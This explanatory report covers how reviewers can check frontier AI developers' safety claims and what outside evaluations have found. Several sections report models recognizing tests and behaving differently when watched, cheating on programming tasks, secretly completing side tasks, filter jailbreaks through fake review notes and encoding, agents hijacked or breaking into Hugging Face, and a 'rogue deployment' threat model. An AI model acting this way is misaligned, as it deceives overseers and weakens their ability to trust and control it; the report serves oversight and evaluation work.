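To check that customers get the model the developer tested, a reviewer can compare answers from the two. Asking the model what it is does not work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually named only their family and developer, and that a hidden instruction could often make a model claim to be a different one.

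Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test instead. The reviewer sends the same prompts to the public service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. A program then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. The program calculates:

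difference = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the program shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the reviewer concludes that the models differ.

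With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically caught altered models, such as those with weights compressed to save money, about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. A provider may have set up its software wrongly, so a difference does not prove dishonesty.

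A provider could also use a different model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Legitimate differences in settings make all the answers more or less surprising, so the test corrects for that shift and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. In 13 of 16 setups, 200 requests gave the test at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped 10% of its answers. The false alarm rate was at most 7% for each of 26 honest services. Two older tests detected no swaps in a comparison on short answers.

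But the new test also detected no substitutions in one of the 16 setups, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings. That setup most resembles a frontier developer quietly serving an older version of its own model.

Anyone can run these tests on an open-weight model, because anyone can get a trusted copy. For Claude or GPT, the public can only compare the service with its own earlier answers. This may show that something has changed, but not whether either version was the one in the system card. An auditor could compare the service with the audited version by saving 250 answers from that version, then buying ordinary access under another name and sending the same prompts. Cai and colleagues note that a provider that recognized the prompts could send them to the audited version, so the auditor would have to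 keep them secret.

If two models gave matching answers, an auditor still wouldn't know whether they had the same safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so they might answer harmless prompts alike even though one has much stronger protections. The auditor would also need to compare their filter settings.

Hardware that signs a statement of what it is running could provide stronger evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "receipts" that would show that a deployed model had passed a required evaluation or had particular safeguards in place. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes statistical comparisons from checks in which both sides use the same random seed, so a reviewer can recalculate the expected answer. All these methods require the developer's cooperation.

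### Internal process

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company and combine documents, conversations with staff and direct access to systems. A document may describe a procedure that nobody follows, and an employee may misremember what happened.

Reviewers can rarely read every record, so they take a sample. Suppose a developer made 60 decisions in a year to release models to customers or staff, and skipped the required safety review in six of them. An auditor who examined 20 decisions at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one skipped review. If the developer had skipped only one, the chance would be one in three. Sampling is good at finding repeated lapses but often misses a single serious one. The auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete list of decisions, which they can check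 against server logs that show when each model started running.

Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as a safety team learning about a release only the day before. The auditor can ask several people the same questions separately and compare their answers. Employees may still withhold information or move sensitive conversations where the auditor cannot see them.

A reviewer would need surprise drills to test OpenAI's 35-second claim. If 60 halts in a row took 35 seconds or less, the reviewer could conclude, by the same arithmetic as for jailbreaks, that no more than about 5% of such halts take longer. The reviewer would also want to plant a false alarm and measure how long staff took to decide on a halt, since that decision caused most of the delay in September.

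The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, so auditors may soon be able to do much of this checking. The European Commission can demand records, but its powers may not cover research jobs, and the public depends on whistleblowers.

### Security of the weights

A thief needs only one route to the model weights, so even a very low failure rate in tests gives little assurance that the weights are secure. The most convincing evidence comes from inspecting the storage and access controls, then hiring skilled attackers to try to get past them.

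Some protections are fairly easy to verify. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the company caps outgoing traffic from the servers storing them at 20 gigabytes a day, copying the weights over the network would take 100 days. A reviewer could check the setting, try to send out a dummy file faster than the cap allows, and see whether anyone noticed. But these checks would not test whether an employee could carry a disk out of the building.

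The reviewer should state in the conclusion what the attackers had to work with, for instance that six specialists with an ordinary employee's login failed to reach the weights in a month. That result would not show that a foreign intelligence service would also fail. A government may know more about such a service's methods, but a private security firm may have more experience breaking into companies.

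In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues include weight storage among the systems on-site evaluators could inspect, but they focus on risks from AI that developers use internally. The public has almost no way to check security.

### Completeness

A developer that claims to have reported everything may be wrong about its test results or its models. To check for missing results, a reviewer needs the logs of every relevant test, including abandoned ones. At AL1, the developer only has to assure testers that its own results do not conflict with theirs, as OpenAI once did for METR. At AL3, testers get full internal reports, which they could compare with the logs and with what staff remember.

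Reviewers can check for an undeclared model through compute accounting, which means looking for unexplained computing power instead of the hidden training run itself. The run is hard to identify because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, training and ordinary use both consist of basic arithmetic, so a chip looks much the same doing either.

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, would take:

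10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The hidden run would take up 8% of the year's capacity. If the company's records account for 90% of its computing, the run could fit in the other 10%, so the records cannot rule it out. If they account for 95%, a run of this size no longer fits, but one of 6 × 10^25 operations does. Larger companies need more exact records, because with a million chips the same run would take up only 0.8% of the year's capacity.

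*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes a chip's useful operations from those that contribute nothing to the finished model. A company could declare that a job took 33 days when efficient software would have finished it in 30, and use the spare three days for something else. The records would look complete, so reviewers would have to rerun parts of the declared jobs to see how much computing they needed.

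Limits on the connections between chips could make it easier to check for large training runs, which need many chips to exchange data quickly. A group of chips with only slow links to the rest cannot have taken part in such a run, so a reviewer can exclude those chips without examining their work.

Researchers have also proposed checking the hardware itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a good chance of finding saved traces of an undeclared run. Under the receipts proposal, signed receipts for all jobs would have to add up to the data center's total capacity but would not reveal what each job contained.

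Companies probably already have much of the information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that developers probably track their computing closely to control costs, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by use. An auditor who trusted the existing records could start with them.

Reviewers depend on test logs, interviews and employees willing to speak to uncover a suppressed test result. Compute accounting would not reveal one. Running a model through a biological weapons test four extra times takes so little computing that even excellent records might not show it.

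### Keeping deep access secure

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who can see enough of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and a helpful-only version could assist a criminal who obtained it. Evaluators also want to keep their test questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They found that most methods of secure access protected the developer's privacy and rarely addressed the evaluator's.

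The oldest solution is for evaluators to work on site, where the developer can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what leaves the building. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices at the banks they inspect and can read files but not change them. In American patent cases, the other side's experts may read source code on a secured computer but cannot take copies. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined, and evaluators could agree to a similar wait before joining a rival developer.

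Two visits in 2026 showed that on-site work is possible at frontier developers. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, and a small team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. But working on-site did not guarantee deep access, as the team at OpenAI could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach. On-site work also does little to protect the evaluator's own secrets if every test runs on the developer's machines.

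Secure enclaves can protect both the developer's model and the reviewer's test data. The 2024 trial by Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined used a public model and public data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that approving and running the test took 28 minutes. Transferring files and computing took only 71 seconds, and the rest went on agreeing what to run, even with everyone on the same call. In the 2026 pilot with Google, the questions came from the private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, according to the technical report *Double Blind Evals* (2026).

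The Google pilot was a black-box test, so evaluators could not see the model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would release selected internal signals but keep the weights hidden. In a separate demonstration, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with OpenMined to let outsiders query a private training dataset without seeing the sensitive data in it.

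Enclaves have weaknesses too. Researchers have broken earlier kinds of secure hardware, and Trask and colleagues warn that spreading a large model across many chips could leak information through the timing of their communication. A developer might reasonably refuse to put its best model in an enclave until somebody has studied this risk, but it would have less reason to refuse an on-site visit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, urges developers and governments not to let security concerns block evaluations critical for safety.

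### Models that recognize tests

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and better access does not solve this problem. During one phase of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, mentioned being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. These figures exclude any cases where the model suspected a test but didn't say so.

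A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Misbehavior in the test is still informative, but good behavior is weaker evidence. Suppose a model gives 3,000 clean results but recognized the test in 80% of them and would always have behaved well in those cases. Only the other 600 results are informative, so the reviewer can conclude that the model misbehaves in less than 0.5% of cases where it doesn't recognize a test, rather than less than 0.1%. In practice the reviewer can conclude even less, because they don't know how often the model recognized the test.

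This affects regulators, auditors and the public. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from better access, but the concern is reasonable. Looking inside a model may reveal that it has recognized something it does not mention in its output. But a detector for this may not work on new models or in new situations, given how badly the lie detectors did on unfamiliar lies.

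Reviewers can rely more on evidence that doesn't come from tests. Records of real work show what a model did in situations that looked less like tests, although reviewers need permission to read them and have to protect users' privacy. Incident logs, staff interviews and compute records don't depend on how the model behaves in a test, but they are better evidence about the company than about what the model might do next.

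### What each reviewer could obtain in December 2026

The auditor's column applies when the developer has consented. The regulator is the European Commission, which has the broadest legal powers, and its column describes what it could demand, whether or not it has done so.

| Claim | Best evidence | Public | Independent auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Long, well-equipped tests of a version without safeguards | Only for open-weight models | Yes, but often with too little time | Yes, for models on the market |
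| Safeguard strength | Sustained attacks by skilled people who know how the filters work | Can disprove a claim by finding a jailbreak | Yes | Yes, for models on the market |
| Identity | Comparison of public answers with the tested version, plus a check of filter settings | Yes for open-weight models; for others, only changes over time | Yes, with saved answers and access to the settings | Yes, with access to both versions and the settings |
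| Internal process | Random samples of records, separate interviews and surprise drills | No, apart from whistleblowers | Partly; embedded access is just beginning | Partly; research may be exempt |
| Security of the weights | Inspection of storage and controls, plus hired attackers | No | Partly, with on-site access and security specialists | Partly; can demand access to the infrastructure |
| Completeness | All test logs, and compute records with too little unexplained to hide a large run | No, apart from leaks | Can catch careless omissions, but probably not determined concealment | Can punish omissions, but may not detect them |

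## What outside reviews of AI developers have found so far

As late as 2024, frontier developers rarely used outside evaluators and gave the few they did use little access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it could not train the model further and never saw the final version.

Outside reviews have since become fairly common, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR lists eight of its own reviews or tests of those two companies' models, safeguards or claims between March and early November 2026. Reviewers have found security flaws, jailbreaks, a miscounted survey and many weak arguments, but they have rarely rejected a developer's main conclusion about how dangerous a model is.

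### Tests by the British and American institutes

Government testers have provided the clearest cases of outsiders finding something a developer had missed. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both institutes could routinely get past the model's built-in safeguards. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

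In 2025 the US center got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a web browser and other software for its user. The center's staff found two previously unknown security flaws. Neither flaw looked useful to an attacker by itself, but when the testers combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, they could take over the computer it was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

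The two institutes also attacked prototypes of Anthropic's filters. They fooled one filter with false notes indicating that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the filter did not recognize it. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards.

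A working attack is convincing evidence because the developer can repeat it, so nobody has to rely on the tester's judgment. But much of the public information about this work comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025, and a company is more likely to describe a flaw it has fixed than one it hasn't. The results also don't show how many flaws the testers missed.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

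In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help a simulated user with tasks such as making drugs or planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they gave few false answers but were less useful. OpenAI's own models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

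A rival developer has the skill to test a frontier model and a commercial reason to look hard for faults, but it may go easy on a competitor that is testing its own models at the same time. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests might be unfair to other developers' models because it had developed the tests on its own.

It is hard to tell whether the exercise changed anything. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it released that model before either company published its results. The companies also tested only models that customers could already use, so neither learned anything about what the other was developing.

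### The review of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. OpenAI explained in the model card that attackers could train such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and that the company could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release. OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself before the release. It trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, a process it called malicious fine-tuning, and then measured the result.

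METR and other outsiders reviewed this method. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests on o4-mini, an earlier model on which OpenAI had tried the method. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR submitted 17 recommendations.

According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test and added a test of laboratory troubleshooting whose answers the model could not have seen in training. Few outside reviews have left such a clear record of what the developer changed.

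The review had a narrow purpose, though. METR helped OpenAI design a better experiment, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. That help was useful, but readers still have to take the company's word that it then ran the experiment properly.

### Checking Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic has asked METR to check whole arguments as well as experiments. In 2025 Anthropic began writing risk reports, which explain why it believes a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as spoiling safety research or planting hidden flaws in code.

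METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. METR also interviewed employees, asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report, and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. METR could publish the checklist's questions but not the answers.

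METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It objected mainly to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to write out simple reasoning about a bad goal, in which case nobody would find that reasoning by reading what the model wrote.

Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

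The next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, ran from February 11 to March 4, 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes more than two dozen questions to Anthropic, some of which led to several rounds of messages. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version of its report. METR read them all and thought that publishing them would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much about the risk.

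METR raised a concern about how Anthropic had surveyed its employees. Anthropic wrote that it had ruled out a high level of research ability in Opus 4.6 mainly because "0 of 16" employees thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic went back to them. There may have been a good reason, such as a badly worded question. METR worried that being singled out had put pressure on them, and it could not tell how much without knowing more about how Anthropic had followed up. The original answers were in the model's system card, so a careful member of the public could also have noticed the discrepancy.

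Other findings required access to non-public information. Anthropic had reported the unflattering result that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. It then told METR privately that the experiment's method was flawed and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

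METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. This was because models can recognize artificial tests and METR knew of misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, for instance, the model had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use that evidence, but such evidence isn't available before a release, when the decision depends most on the developer's argument.

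Anthropic revised this report as well, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the earlier version because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing only the later review would have made Anthropic's original work look better than it was.

The nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic require redactions or veto the whole review. Anthropic made METR reword one minor issue and did not use the veto. METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, so they would have had reason to ask questions if it had never appeared.

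### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR came closest to rejecting one of Anthropic's conclusions in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) replied that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

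That evidence again included a small survey of employees. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic had also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating it completely.

METR still accepted the conclusion, for reasons not in the report. METR's own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't do research in some key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any. METR also wrote a second review to match the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

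The next assessment was much larger. METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing on October 29, and held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they did not ask to use the unreleased models and were not given the chance.

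Outside reviewers could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

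The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it would be unfair to call it false. But Anthropic left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure it was. Even a very good reviewer would have missed this without the private version of the report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

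METR also made its own estimate, concluding that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Bot Mutiny reports that the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's confidence therefore came partly from evidence other than benchmarks.

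Readers can't judge most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if the industry is already moving too quickly, as some people think. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which findings they must take on trust.

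### Four companies at once

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined how each company used AI agents internally, and did not tie the work to any one model's release. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they monitored these models.

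METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it robust enough to survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The report came out on May 19, two months after the assessment ended. In July, OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board while breaking into Hugging Face. This wasn't a rogue deployment by METR's full definition, since the agents were running in a test OpenAI had started, but METR's general worry was well founded.

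The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, so outsiders cannot know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims, which it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It did so partly to stay on good terms with them.

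Outside specialists have also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. METR (2026) reports that it found several new weaknesses during a three-week exercise at Anthropic, but that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. Companies probably benefit more from this kind of review than from a second opinion on their reasoning, because they can fix what the testers find.

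### Why evaluators wanted to move inside

Short tests before a release often don't settle the important questions. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. eWeek (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. The second figure was beyond the range METR considers reliable for its test.

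METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It said that a convincing assessment of whether a model might sabotage its own developer could require much deeper collaboration with the company.

Outside tests also often came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested finished models, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

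In September, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Beyond testing finished models, they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Within days, the heads of several other companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, made similar calls or promises.

Evaluators moved quickly to say what such promises ought to contain. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, set five conditions:

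1. The evaluators must be independent and control what they write. No frontier company may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should host several organizations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish both findings and evidence. The company may redact only to protect things such as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only through a time-limited process.
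4. A company must not retaliate over an unflattering result, and evaluators need funding that would survive one.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.

The signatories wanted embedded evaluation to add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, and not to replace them.

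### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic began an outside review on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can still require some redactions but has given up the veto it held in March.

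Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take away its access at any time. Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, whereas bank supervisors, which Amodei had offered as a precedent, can compel banks. But METR's November review of the August risk report shows that evaluators without that power can still contradict a company in public. METR did most of that work before October 15, so no published assessment yet shows how useful the new terms are.

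OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

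Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. A more restrictive term prevents Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had declined and how this limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule would keep rumors and misunderstandings out of the report, but it would also make interviews much less useful as evidence.

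METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run that OpenAI selected. The assessment would not cover a problem in any other run, even if METR's staff suspected one.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he argues that the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised in September, because OpenAI gives its assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on each project's needs. That is neither employee-level access nor what the open letter asked for. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

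### What the published record leaves out

The published reviews are probably more favorable to developers than a complete set would be. Until recently a company could usually stop an evaluator from publishing, and a company that expected a bad review could decline to have one. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its risk assessments, but not xAI, which may have used other reviewers. Most of the detailed reviews are of Anthropic, which has let METR publish dozens of criticisms of its reports. Those criticisms don't show that Anthropic's reasoning is worse than that of companies whose reasoning no outsider has examined in public.

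The terms for publishing outside reviews have improved. In March, Anthropic could veto METR's review, and by November METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Redactions can be harmless. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was removed from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

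But reviewers with deeper access also see more evidence that the company won't let them publish. In October 2025, METR was reviewing a written report and thought Anthropic had cut relatively little from the public version. A year later, METR had internal data on unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. An embedded evaluator would learn more but might be able to publish a smaller share of it, unless companies accept something like the letter's time limit on redactions. A detail about training that would help a rival today may be of little use to them in a year, and publishing it then would let other evaluators check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

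## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord will choose its own outside auditor, and developers will do the same under the Illinois law from 2028. An auditor chosen this way knows the client can pick a different one next time. Suppose a firm charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for ten years. A harsh report that loses the client could cost the firm $10 million in fees, while a lenient one costs it nothing unless somebody discovers what the report left out. The developer can encourage leniency without asking for it by replacing auditors who cause trouble, because other auditors will notice.

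A reviewer who refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer for access. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens from them, and it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage over a current evaluation. A nonprofit evaluator may want continued access even more than an accounting firm wants next year's fee, because without access the nonprofit can't do the work it exists to do.

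METR's record offers mixed evidence on whether a reviewer can stay independent of the companies it assesses. When it assessed four companies in early 2026, it avoided inviting comparisons between them, partly to stay on good terms. But in November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic while six METR employees were working at Anthropic with the company's permission.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

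The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. A certified private firm visited each plant in the study three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and smoke. The plant chose and paid the firm.

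This system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

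The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places and arrived unannounced. The auditors knew the odds of a recheck.
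4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other 240 plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of those plants too, without having warned the auditors that this might happen.

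The old system was largely corrupt. For airborne particles, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met it, but rechecks showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

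The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the decrease was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants many times over the limit, so a plant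 slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

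### Which parts would work for AI?

A government could copy the random assignment, the central fund and the rechecks, but it would probably need to assign auditors for longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year where learning a client's books takes a lot of work, and learning a frontier developer's systems surely takes at least as much.

Random rechecks are less of a deterrent because there are so few frontier developers. If an overseer rechecks 20% of audits, an audit firm that falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, compared with 49% for a firm that falsifies three. But with so few developers, an overseer could feasibly recheck most of the audits.

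The bigger difference is that pollution has an agreed measure. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. Some AI claims can be checked in the same way. For example, a second team could repeat the timing of OpenAI's emergency halts, or the comparison between the model customers use and the one the auditor tested.

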